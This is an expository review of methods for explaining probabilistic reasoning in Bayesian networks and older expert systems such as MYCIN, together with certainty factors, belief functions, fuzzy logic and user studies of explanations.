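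The modeller adds a node for the story as a whole, with an arrow to each element. If the story is true, every element is true with probability 1, so evidence for one element makes the others more likely. Suppose a story has a probability of 10%, and that if it is false, the suspect still had a motive with probability 0.3 and an opportunity with probability 0.2. Proof of the motive raises the probability of the story to 27%. It also raises the probability that the suspect had an opportunity from 28% to 42%, without any new evidence about where the suspect was. The reasoning is valid if the figures are right, but a juror should know that the 42% depends partly on how the modeller put the story together.

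The resulting explanation describes each story, the evidence for it and its quality. A good story is complete (it has every element of its template), consistent and plausible, three criteria that come from psychological work on jurors.

A juror may take a story's completeness as a sign that it is true, but adding details to a story cannot make it more probable. "She killed him for the insurance money, using a key he had given her" is more complete than "she killed him". Suppose that, if she killed him, the motive and the key are independent and each has a probability of one half. The longer story is then only a quarter as probable as the shorter one.

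Detail has a legitimate use because it gives investigators something to check. If they find that the key exists, the story may become more probable relative to its rivals. Vlek and colleagues tell modellers to expand an element of a story only if evidence about its details exists or could be found. They also report a story's quality separately from its evidential support, which helps a juror notice when a well-constructed story is poorly supported. Their stories are mutually exclusive but don't necessarily cover every possibility, so a trial can still go wrong in the same way as the investigation of the missing money.

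### Arguments for and against

A story describes what may have happened, but not how the evidence supports it. In *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016) therefore turn the network into arguments a lawyer might use.

Their method first builds a "support graph" for the variable of interest, such as whether the suspect committed the crime. The graph shows which nearby variables could support a conclusion about that variable, which other variables could support those, and so on. It does not depend on the evidence, so the program can reuse it when the evidence changes. The program then enters the observations, builds arguments from them, and uses the network's probabilities to set each argument's strength. An argument attacks another if it reaches the opposite of one of the other's conclusions, and defeats it unless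 the attacking argument is weaker.

In their example, a psychologist's report supports the claim that the suspect had a motive, and the motive and a DNA match together support the claim that he committed the crime. With their figures, the probability of guilt is 94%, but it falls to 13% if the suspect turns out to have an identical twin. Like the double in the eyewitness case, the twin takes away the force of the match without being evidence of innocence.

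Argumentation theory calls this kind of objection an "undercutter", which attacks the inference from evidence to conclusion, whereas a "rebuttal" attacks the conclusion itself. Timmer and colleagues use only rebuttals, so they can represent the discovery of a twin only as a change in the strength of an argument. A lawyer would probably find it clearer to read that the match no longer proves anything. An argument is also either defeated or not, so a narrow win looks like an overwhelming one unless the program prints the strengths as well.

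*Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes these arguments as faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the result, and as efficient to compute for a class of networks. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, notes that when several premises support one conclusion, the method doesn't separate their effects, so a reader cannot tell which of them matters.

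### Factor arguments

Sevilla's alternative treats an argument as a set of observations and rules for passing on their effects. Each rule is one of the network's local tables, or "factors", after which the method is named. In the full chest clinic network, an abnormal film can result from tuberculosis or cancer. Suppose a patient has an abnormal film but no tuberculosis. The argument uses the film's table to move from the film to the node "tuberculosis or cancer". It then uses that node's table and the absence of tuberculosis to move to cancer.

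To find the effect of a rule on each value of its conclusion, the program calculates

effect = (sum of table entries × incoming evidence) / (sum of table entries)

where both sums run over the other variables in the table. The division is meant to separate what the evidence contributes from what the table already contained. The strength of the argument is the natural logarithm of the effect on the value of interest, divided by the average effect on the other values. In the example, the film is abnormal with probability 0.98 if the patient has either disease and 0.05 otherwise, a ratio of 19.6. Since tuberculosis is absent, the whole ratio passes on to cancer, and the strength is log 19.6 = 2.98.

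The program must also decide whether to present two arguments together. Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives their joint effect. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two that are not. A and B each have a probability of one half, and C is true exactly when both are true. Learning A multiplies the odds of C by 3, and so does learning B. Multiplying the two effects would raise the odds from 1/3 to 3, a probability of 75%. But C is certain if A and B are both true, so the program has to present them as one argument.

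In practice, the program joins arguments only if their joint effect differs from their separate effects by more than a chosen threshold in log odds. At the clinic, the film alone multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.9 under this method, and the absence of tuberculosis alone leaves them unchanged. Together they multiply the odds by 19.6, so they belong in one argument.

The program then sorts the arguments by strength and uses templates to turn the strongest into text. The text lists the observations and describes each step, using "causes" for steps from cause to effect and "is evidence that" for steps in the other direction. The program uses "strongly" more likely for a change of more than 1 in log odds, and "moderately" more likely for a change between 0.5 and 1. Where two causes compete, it can add a contrast, for example that lung disease usually suggests cancer and that the absence of tuberculosis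 makes this more certain. It can also produce a one-sentence version, whose conclusion in this case is that the patient has lung cancer.

That conclusion omits the starting probability. In the standard network, 5.5% of patients have lung cancer, and an argument of strength 2.98 raises this to 53%. If only one patient in 1,000 had it, the same argument would raise the probability to 2%, but the program would still print that we infer lung cancer. "Strongly more likely" is accurate in both cases, but "we infer that" somewhat overstates the first result and is misleading for the second.

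### Testing the arguments on Harry

Sevilla and colleagues call their definition of a step's effect "purely heuristic", so they checked whether the arguments reproduce the network's answers. They multiplied the starting odds by the effects of all the arguments and compared the result with ordinary message passing, using 200 random questions for each of seven networks. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, though the two methods ranked the probabilities in much the same order. In Sevilla's earlier test on ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients, the average error was 8.6 points, compared with 22.4 for ignoring the evidence. Measured in log odds, however, the median error was no better than for ignoring the evidence. The number of possible arguments also grows so quickly that Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method only for networks of around 20 variables.

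Users liked the explanations, but Harry's network shows how they can mislead. To find the effect of the sneeze on the cold, the program adds up the table entries with and without an allergy, giving both the same weight. It is in effect assuming that half of all visitors have an allergy, when only 8% do. The program therefore calculates that the sneeze multiplies the odds of a cold by 2.1 instead of 12.6, giving a probability of 15% instead of 52%. Every change is in the right direction, but the paw marks lower the probability to 13% instead of 27%, and the barking then raises it to 14% instead of 45%.

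The mistake also affects which arguments the program shows. The paw marks and the barking matter only in combination with the sneeze. The method understates the effect of that combination, so the joint effect differs from the separate ones by only 0.12 in log odds. With the threshold of 0.5 used in Sevilla's examples, the program would present the sneeze by itself and give the other two findings a strength of zero, so the user might never read about the dog. Weighting the allergy by its actual probability, as Pearl's messages do, restores the ratio of 12.6 for the sneeze.

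## Other ways of calculating with uncertainty

Some researchers replaced probability with another calculus instead of trying to explain it, partly in the hope that people would find the replacement more natural. Three well-known replacements are certainty factors, belief functions and fuzzy logic. Each can be judged by the same criteria as a Bayesian network: whether people can understand its inputs, whether they can understand its steps, and whether they can trace a result to its sources.

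### A MYCIN consultation

MYCIN's explanations often read very well. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print part of a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN answers that this will help to determine the category of the organism. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to a family called the Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN shows the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. It answers "You said so" when the physician asks how it got the result of the stain.

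MYCIN can do this because it keeps a tree of every goal and every rule it tried, including which rules failed and why. A physician can therefore trace a conclusion back to the rules and answers behind it.

The trace shows less of the uncertainty. It lists "facultative" as an established fact, and only a physician who asks HOW learns that the rule behind it gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that MYCIN interpreted WHY as a question about which rule needed the information, and could not justify the rule itself. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, concludes that the traces were inadequate for most purposes except debugging.

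### Combining 0.6 and 0.4

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that is supposed to measure how much some evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference. MYCIN combines factors as follows:

- *A chain of rules.* Multiply the rule's factor by the factor of its premise, or by 0 if the premise has a negative factor.
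- *Two findings for the same hypothesis.* Factors x and y combine to x + y − xy.
- *One finding for and one against.* The result is (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|).

If the other premises in the consultation are certain, the uncertain "facultative" reduces the factor for the Enterobacteriaceae to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one finding supports a hypothesis with a factor of 0.6 and another with 0.4, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76. This step is easy to explain in words, since the first finding leaves 0.4 of the doubt and the second removes 40% of that.

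It is much harder to say what the 0.76 means. MYCIN's creators originally defined a certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, from the mid-1980s, showed that this definition conflicts with their own rules for combining factors. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 40%, and one finding has a factor of 0.7 and another has −0.5. Under the definition, the final probability is 41% if the favourable finding comes first and 76% if it comes second. MYCIN's rule gives a combined factor of 0.4 in either order.

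Heckerman therefore worked backwards. He listed the properties that the creators wanted, for instance that the order of the evidence should not matter, and asked which quantities built from probabilities have them. Every such quantity turns out to depend only on the likelihood ratio. One version reproduces MYCIN's rule exactly:

certainty factor = 1 − 1 / likelihood ratio (for supporting evidence)

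On this reading, 0.6 means that the finding is 2.5 times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, and 0.4 means that it is 1.67 times as probable. Multiplying the two gives 4.17, which converts back to 0.76. So MYCIN was in effect applying Bayes' rule without the starting probability.

But there are infinitely many such readings. Heckerman mostly uses (likelihood ratio − 1) / (likelihood ratio + 1), under which 0.6 stands for a ratio of 4 and the combined factor is 0.81. The combined factors are close, but an expert would have to know which reading applied before giving a number. The difference from the original definition is far larger. For a disease with a starting probability of 1%, a factor of 0.76 means a final probability of 76% under the original definition and 4% under the reading that matches the rule.

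The experts had no such guidance. Interviewers asked questions like "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", which ask for a level of belief, but the program treated the answer as a change in belief. Certainty factors as MYCIN used them therefore fail the test of meaningful inputs. Heckerman proposes asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis starts at 50% and to give its probability after the finding. Under the probabilistic reading, an answer of 80% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 and a certainty factor of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

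### What a fixed factor assumes

A rule keeps the same factor whatever other information the program has, which made rules easy to add one at a time. Heckerman showed that using fixed factors amounts to assuming that all the findings for a hypothesis are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

Harry's sneeze violates the assumption, because its likelihood ratio for a cold changes when he sees the paw marks and again when he hears the barking. On Heckerman's usual reading, the rule "if sneezing, then cold" would need a certainty factor of 0.85, then 0.62, then 0.81, but MYCIN's format allows only one. A programmer could add rules for sneezing with paw marks and for sneezing with paw marks and barking, but would have to anticipate each combination. Wyatt calls the belief that rules are separate pieces of knowledge a "myth of modularity", because a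 rule's contribution depends on which other rules are present.

The assumption is also a problem when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose an infection must come from organism 1, 2 or 3. "Not organism 3" means organism 1 if one test has ruled out organism 2, but it means organism 2 if a different test has ruled out organism 1. A stain result that is independent of these tests given "not organism 3" must therefore be equally probable whether the infection comes from organism 1 or organism 2, so it cannot distinguish them. MYCIN had many sets of three or more rival hypotheses.

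Chaining rules also loses information. In Heckerman's example, liking parties is evidence that someone is an extrovert (certainty factor 0.8), liking solo backpacking trips is evidence against it (−0.5), and extroverts are more likely to do social work (0.4). If all we know about someone is that they like solo trips, MYCIN gives social work a factor of 0, because it ignores premises with negative factors. If being an introvert counts against social work as much as being an extrovert counts for it, the factor should be −0.2.

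MYCIN still performed as well as specialists. Heckerman cites a sensitivity analysis in which changing the factors had little effect on its performance, and suggests that a careful treatment of uncertainty may not have been critical to its task. The ".8" in the trace may therefore have had little to do with the advice.

MYCIN's creators had rejected Bayesian methods as unworkable in any realistic system. Wyatt counters with the example of a simple Bayesian program from Leeds for abdominal pain, which used 55 findings and halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals. Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, later concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that Bayesian networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

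### Ignorance and disbelief

Belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, let a program leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose a neighbour tells Harry that his new acquaintance keeps a cat. There is a 60% chance that the neighbour knows, and otherwise the remark is worthless. The theory assigns a "mass" of 0.6 to "cat" and the other 0.4 to "cat or no cat" rather than to "no cat", because a worthless remark is not evidence against a cat.

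Formally, the masses are non-negative numbers assigned to sets of possible answers, and they add up to 1. Two quantities follow for any set A:

- *Belief* in A is the total mass of the non-empty sets that lie entirely within A.
- *Plausibility* of A is 1 minus the belief that A is false.

Belief in a cat is 0.6 and its plausibility is 1. If Harry had evidence against a cat to degree 0.4, belief in a cat might still be 0.6, but its plausibility would also be 0.6. If Harry knew nothing, all the mass would go to the set of all answers, so belief in a cat would be 0 and its plausibility would be 1. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish someone who knows nothing about the household from someone who knows that exactly half of such households have cats.

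Dempster's rule combines two independent pieces of evidence. It multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and assigns the product to whatever answers the two sets have in common:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

The conflict, K, is the sum of the products for pairs of sets with no elements in common. We discard these products and divide the rest by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

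Suppose a second neighbour, with a 40% chance of knowing, also reports a cat. The chance that both remarks are worthless is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so belief in a cat is 0.76. MYCIN's rule gives the same number for 0.6 and 0.4, but this calculation is at least as easy to understand.

However, the belief of 0.76 measures only what the two neighbours contribute and ignores how common cats are. A reader could easily mistake it for the probability of a cat. If Harry adds as a third piece of evidence that 10% of houses have a cat, belief in the cat drops to 32%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a starting probability of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 4.17, which corresponded to 0.76 in MYCIN.

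### Two doctors who disagree

Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic, devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the calculation. The doctors' opinions overlap only on the tumour, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is the conflict, K. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, and so assigns the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

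One reply is that the rule's result follows from the doctors' figures. According to *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022), Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are completely reliable. The first doctor ruled out concussion by assigning it nothing, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only the tumour is left. Probability has no advantage here, since Bayes' rule gives the same certainty if one treats the doctors' figures as the probabilities of their findings given each disease.

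A real doctor who says "99% meningitis" does not mean that concussion is impossible. The usual remedy is to discount each source before combining them. If a source is reliable to degree α, the program multiplies its masses by α and moves the remaining 1 − α to the set of all the answers. The result changes dramatically:

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
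|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 49% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 47% | 1% | 5% |

Doubting each doctor by just one percentage point removes the paradox. This defends the theory well, but it also shows how much the result depends on the amount of doubt, which Zadeh's example left out.

Others would skip the division by 1 − K, so that the tumour gets 0.0001 and the other 0.9999 is reported as contradiction. This warns the physician that something is wrong with the opinions. Defenders of the normalised rule also say that users should check the conflict before accepting a result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this "trivially true" but objects that users have no theory for judging beforehand when to trust the rule. It proposes a different combining rule.

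The argument has gone on for decades. *DSmT*, which also favours other rules, objects that one defender, Haenni, solved a modified version of the example and left the original unsolved. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* uses possibility theory to assess each diagnosis from each doctor separately. This avoids the false certainty, but a physician who has heard two opposite opinions still needs a way to interpret them together.

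### Explaining a ship's delay

Strat and Lowrance (1989), who used belief functions, wrote in *Explaining Evidential Analyses* that there was a "basic difficulty" in generating explanations for expert systems that reason with numerical measures. They added that systems based on belief functions had only the most rudimentary facilities for explanation. They agreed with Cohen and Grinberg about the difficulty, but responded by keeping the numbers and analysing them.

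An example in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning* (Xu and Smets, 1996) shows why the steps are hard to read. A captain wants to know how many days late a ship will arrive, from 0 to 6. Loading problems, maintenance or a forecast of bad weather may delay its departure, and bad weather or repairs may delay it at sea. The calculation gives masses for 29 sets of days, including 0.00007 for "0, 2 or 4 days" and 0.00005 for "1, 2, 3 or 5 days". Seven possible answers allow up to 127 such sets. Xu and Smets concede that the raw masses are difficult to interpret, so they report beliefs and plausibilities for a few useful groups of days instead.

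Strat's method explains such a result by sensitivity analysis. The program slightly reduces the reliability of one piece of evidence, as in the discounting of the doctors, and measures how fast belief and plausibility change. It repeats this for each piece of evidence and reports the most influential. Xu and Smets proved that if the program doesn't divide by 1 − K, the rate of change is exactly the difference between the results with and without that evidence. For the conclusion that the ship will be at most one day late, their figures imply:

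| Evidence left out | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Loading | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Forecast | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Maintenance | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The forecast matters most. Without it, the captain would have no positive reason to expect the ship within a day of schedule, and little reason to doubt that it would arrive then. The forecast raises belief and lowers plausibility because it is partly evidence of good weather and partly evidence of bad. Maintenance raises belief without lowering plausibility, so it only supports an early arrival. A probability could not show this difference between evidence that favours a conclusion and evidence that mainly reduces ignorance.

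The method has the same weakness as leaving out Harry's findings one at a time. The three items raise belief by 0.18, 0.27 and 0.08, which add up to about twice the total belief of 0.27. Xu and Smets also measure how much information each item provides, and these amounts do add up when the items are independent. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* describes Horizon, a program that uses this measure to highlight the most influential evidence and name the least influential. But the measure gives only the amount of information, so a user still needs to find out which conclusion the evidence supports.

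Sensitivity analysis would have immediately shown how fragile Zadeh's result is. If only the first doctor is doubted, by 1%, belief in the tumour falls from 100% to 2% and belief in concussion rises to 98%. Sensitivity analysis therefore makes belief functions reasonably traceable, even where the individual steps are unreadable.

### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic deals with vague words. A room at 27 °C might be "hot" to degree 0.4 and "warm" to degree 0.6. The 0.4 is the degree to which 27 °C fits the word "hot", not a 40% chance that the room is hot, since the temperature is already known. Under the standard rules, "A and B" gets the smaller of the two degrees, "A or B" gets the larger, and "not A" gets 1 minus the degree of A.

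Suppose a fan follows four rules, and the air is "humid" to degree 0.75 and "dry" to degree 0.25. Every rule applies to some extent:

| Rule | Degree | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|
| If warm and dry, run slowly. | 0.25 | 20% |
| If warm and humid, run at medium speed. | 0.60 | 50% |
| If hot and dry, run at medium speed. | 0.25 | 50% |
| If hot and humid, run fast. | 0.40 | 90% |

A common method averages the speeds, weighted by the degrees, which gives 56%. Anyone can read and criticise the four rules, but no single rule gives 56%, so explaining it means listing all four with their degrees. If there were five measurements and each fell where two words overlap, 2⁵ = 32 rules would apply at once. Each rule would still be clear, but nobody could see at a glance why the answer was 56% and not 65%.

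Averaging can also turn sensible rules into a bad decision. Suppose a vehicle has an obstacle straight ahead. One rule is to steer 30° to the left and another is to steer 30° to the right. If both have equal weight, averaging them sends the vehicle straight ahead. A designer can prevent this by having the program choose one rule, but someone who approved each rule separately might not see the need.

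The inputs are only partly meaningful. People understand "hot", but the 0.4 depends on where the designer drew the curve for "hot", and another designer could reasonably have chosen 0.6. Cheeseman argues that probability can also handle vague categories. He would describe a typical member of the category and how far members usually differ from it, then calculate how likely an object's features would be if it belonged to the category. This gives the number a clearer meaning, but it assumes we can say what a typical hot room is like.

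Using fuzzy degrees as degrees of belief is a mistake. If the probability that Harry has a cold is 45%, the probability that he doesn't is 55%. The fuzzy rule for "and" would then give 0.45 to his both having and not having a cold, which is impossible. The same result is tolerable for vague words, since 27 °C can be hot in a way and also not really hot. Cheeseman cites Richard Cox's theorem that any numerical measure of plausibility that meets a few reasonable conditions must follow the laws of probability. This counts against fuzzy logic as a theory of evidence, but not as a way of describing temperatures. MYCIN nevertheless applied the fuzzy rules for "and" and "or" to evidence in its premises, which Heckerman found inconsistent with its other assumptions.

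Possibility theory, which grew out of fuzzy logic, has one advantage for explanation. Its calculations use only maximums and minimums, and Farreny and Prade build explanations on this in *Positive and Negative Explanations of Uncertain Reasoning in the Framework of Possibility Theory*. Suppose one line of reasoning has links of strength 0.9 and 0.7, and another has links of 0.8 and 0.5. Each line is as strong as its weakest link, and the conclusion is as strong as the strongest line, so the result is 0.7. A program can point to the single link responsible. The drawback is that agreement between lines doesn't strengthen the conclusion. If the second line were also worth 0.7, the conclusion would stay at 0.7, whereas certainty factors would raise it to 0.91.

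### The argument from imitation

Supporters of rules often argued more generally that rules are easier to explain than probability because they are closer to human reasoning, and people find it easy to follow reasoning that resembles their own. Sember and Zukerman report that builders of expert systems largely overlooked Bayesian networks on the grounds that these networks "do not correspond to the human inference mechanism".

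Henrion and Druzdzel answered that the rivals had not been shown to describe human reasoning any better, and that a successful imitation would copy human errors. Explaining away illustrates both points. The people who thought aloud about Harry lowered their belief in a cold when he saw the paw marks. A program with the single rule "if sneezing, then cold" would not, so it would imitate them badly. Rottman and Hastie's students often failed to explain away at all, and the same program might imitate them rather well. But it would then repeat their mistake, and its explanation would give them no reason to notice it.

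The argument also holds only if the calculus is what makes a trace readable. MYCIN's trace is readable because it names medical goals and findings in a sensible order. If the 0.8 in it were a probability or a likelihood ratio, the wording would hardly change.

A weaker but more convincing version of the argument is that explanations should fit what their readers know and how they prefer to think, as Henrion and Druzdzel's stories and sign traces do. But a program can produce such explanations while calculating with probabilities.

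### What a single probability leaves out

The rival methods express things that a single probability does not. A certainty factor, properly defined, separates the effect of evidence from the starting belief, although a likelihood ratio does this more clearly. Fuzzy degrees describe how well a vague word fits, not how likely something is.

Of these alternatives, belief functions offer the most information. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much the evidence leaves open, and the conflict K measures how much the sources disagree. *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, 1992) interprets the theory in terms of ordinary probability, with intervals of possible values to represent ignorance. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* shows that probabilities, belief functions and possibility measures are all special cases of one mathematical theory of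 upper and lower bounds. On this view, the methods differ in how much detail they keep, with a single probability keeping the least.

The extra detail can make it harder to decide, though. Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, notes that the theory of belief functions lacked a formal decision procedure, and that no theory can recommend an action from insufficient information without further assumptions. If Harry takes medicine when a cold is at least 40% probable, he can't decide from a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8 alone, because 40% lies between them.

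A range of probabilities may be the honest answer, and a Bayesian network can give one too. The probability that Harry has a cold can fall on either side of his 40% threshold, depending on the assumed chance that a dog leaves paw marks. A program that reported the range would show him that his decision depends on this assumption.

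## What experiments with people show

According to Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), most researchers who propose a way of explaining Bayesian networks never show it systematically to potential users. Those who do have measured four different things. Suppose a program has told Harry why the barking raised the probability of a cold from 27% to 45%. A researcher could then test:

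- whether he can answer questions about the reasoning, such as what would follow if the barking came from a television
- whether he makes better judgements, for instance about taking cold medicine
- whether he says that he understands
- whether he trusts the program

Correct answers to questions about the reasoning are the best evidence that the steps are meaningful, provided the explanation doesn't already contain those answers. If the program prints "the barking makes a cold more likely" and the researcher asks whether barking makes a cold more or less likely, Harry can answer correctly by repeating the sentence. To answer the question about the television, he has to use the step. People can also judge whether a meaningful step is plausible, so an even better test would be to insert a false step and see whether he objects.

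Better judgements are weaker evidence, because Harry could improve his decisions just by adopting the program's 45%. His own reports of understanding or trust are weaker still, because in the Social Security experiment described earlier, people who received empty explanations were as satisfied as people who received useful ones.

### Forty questions about rats and sunscreen

Nyberg and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether people can answer questions about the reasoning. They recruited English speakers in the UK through an online platform and taught them the basics with a small network about a car battery. Only people who answered at least half of the tutorial questions correctly could continue. Fifty-five people, about three in ten of those who started, never reached the main study because they failed, ran out of time or gave up.

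The researchers randomly divided the other 124 into four groups of 30 to 32. One group saw explanations in words, another saw them as colours and animations on the graph, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then answered 40 multiple-choice questions about two small networks, one about laboratory rats and the other the one about the beach and the sunscreen. They earned 25p for each correct answer. The table shows how much each kind of explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with no explanation.

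| Type of question (number) | Example | Words | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (4) | Where do people mainly buy the ice cream? (The story says.) | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Control with reasoning (9) | With nothing else known, does the absence of bruising make peeling less likely? | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Finding (11) | Which finding would most raise the probability of the skin condition? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
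| Common effect (7) | How much would peeling raise it if nobody knew about the mutation? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Path (6) | How much does the sunscreen raise it by making a beach visit more likely? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Path with reasoning (3) | What would happen if we also learned that the person ate ice cream? | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

These are large effects. If someone had a 40% chance of answering correctly without help, words and pictures together would raise it to 90% for a question about findings and 78% for a question about a common effect. Across the three question types that improved, explanations added between 21 and 51 correct answers per hundred questions. The researchers had expected no improvement on the control questions, since the story and the graph already contained what people needed to answer them.

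The evidence for combining words with pictures is weaker. The combination clearly beat pictures alone on questions about findings. Nyberg and colleagues also write that it beat words alone on questions about paths, with a p-value below 0.05, but their detailed table gives 0.075. The pictures-only group happened to score lower on a test of spatial ability, but adjusting for this did not change the conclusions.

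### Answers that people could copy

The question about ice cream requires two steps. Eating ice cream suggests that the person visited the beach, and a beach visit makes the skin condition more likely. The explanations described only the second step, so people had to infer the first from the story. None of the three groups with explanations did significantly better than the group without them. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to the short training. Three questions are too few to prove much, but they were the only ones that required people to combine an explanation with something else they knew.

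On the questions where people's answers improved, they could often copy the answer from the text. According to the text about the sunscreen, using it makes a beach visit more likely, which "in turn greatly increases" the probability of the condition. The correct answer to the example question about paths is "greatly increases". The researchers acknowledge that people could take answers fairly directly from the text. So the experiment shows that people can find the right step in an explanation and report it. This result has some value, because readers of the text about peeling had to distinguish the effect with the mutation from the effect without it. But the experiment doesn't show that people could reason with the step or would have noticed if it was wrong.

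### Is a bare network transparent?

Nyberg and colleagues start by observing that people call Bayesian networks transparent but have trouble understanding them. The results from participants who received no explanations seem to confirm this. They saw the graph, the probabilities and a scale defining terms such as "moderately increases", but did much worse on three types of question than participants who received explanations. A graph with a probability beside each node is not enough to show most people how the evidence affected the conclusion.

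However, participants could not open the local probability tables or add and remove findings, as users of ordinary network software can, so some of the answers were not on the screen. The researchers had built two versions of each network that looked alike but had different correct answers, so even someone who understood networks well could hardly have worked out which path mattered more from the graph and probabilities alone. With ordinary software, they could have removed the mutation from the evidence and watched the probability change.

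The baseline is therefore evidence against the belief that people can understand a network just by looking at it. It doesn't test Pearl's claim about the steps, because no one in the experiment saw his messages.

Participants also rated the system's usability on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50 without explanations, 58 with words, 59 with pictures and 60 with both. Participants with higher marks tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.41), although nobody had told them their marks. Once the researchers took the marks into account, the kind of explanation made no detectable difference to the ratings. The ratings were therefore a limited guide to how well participants had done, accounting for only about a sixth of the variation in marks.

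### Trainees in the operating room

Two early tests appeared when Bayesian networks were still new. Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference*, described a program that explained updates by Bayes' rule and took account of people's biases in making such inferences. He reported that untrained users accepted it and it improved their understanding. A version titled *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* calls these results preliminary. It also criticises builders of expert systems for assuming that an English paraphrase of a program's actions is enough to make people understand them.

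The second test, *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, is still one of the few to measure professional judgements. Six residents and seven fourth-year medical students diagnosed ten cases from anaesthesia. For each case, they first wrote down their own diagnoses and then consulted the patient-monitoring network ALARM. In half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged which diagnoses were correct. This gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without:

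| What changed after using the computer | Network alone | Network with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| User added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a smaller share of the list | 13 | 16 |
| User's planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 |

The explanations mainly stopped users from making new mistakes. This suggests that a network can mislead people who see only its probabilities, even when its leading diagnosis is right.

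The trainees also seemed more critical of ALARM when they had explanations. They rated its model as failing to capture the essence of the situation in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10). If it is real, it is a good sign, because someone who can see how a network reasons should be better able to see what it leaves out. Explanations did not make the advice seem more helpful.

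Suermondt and Cooper had selected only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, a reasonable precaution against misleading the participants. As a result, agreeing with the program always counted as an improvement, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help a doctor reject bad advice or just make any advice more persuasive. The gain in confidence is welcome only if the program is right. The numbers are also small. The statistical tests appear to treat the 130 assessments as independent, although they came from only 13 people. The tests also appear to be one-sided, and a two-sided test on the new wrong diagnoses would give a p-value of about 0.06 instead of the reported 0.03.

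### Asking people whether they understood

Other researchers have relied on what users say. Sevilla and colleagues tested factor arguments, which trace the path from evidence to conclusion in words, using the standard teaching example of a network about lung disease. The 25 participants were professional contacts of the researchers and worked in computer science and engineering, although the paper describes the test as an evaluation in the medical domain. The researchers kept the answers of 21 participants.

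Each participant compared three explanations of the same result. The baseline reported how the probability had changed. An "incremental" method by Kyrimi and colleagues sorted the evidence by whether it supported the change. The third explanation was a factor argument. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each explanation helped them understand how and why the probability had changed. Factor arguments scored 4.1, and the other two both scored 3.2. Factor arguments also received 27 of the 41 votes for the most helpful explanation, compared with 9 for the baseline and 5 for the incremental method.

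That is a clear preference, but nobody checked whether the participants had understood correctly. This matters because factor arguments can badly misstate the strength of evidence. In Harry's case, the method would put the probability of a cold after the sneeze at 15% instead of 52%, and a reader could still find the explanation very clear and rate it highly. The incremental method scored slightly below the bare baseline, partly because some participants couldn't see why it had disregarded some of the evidence, which may be a fair complaint.

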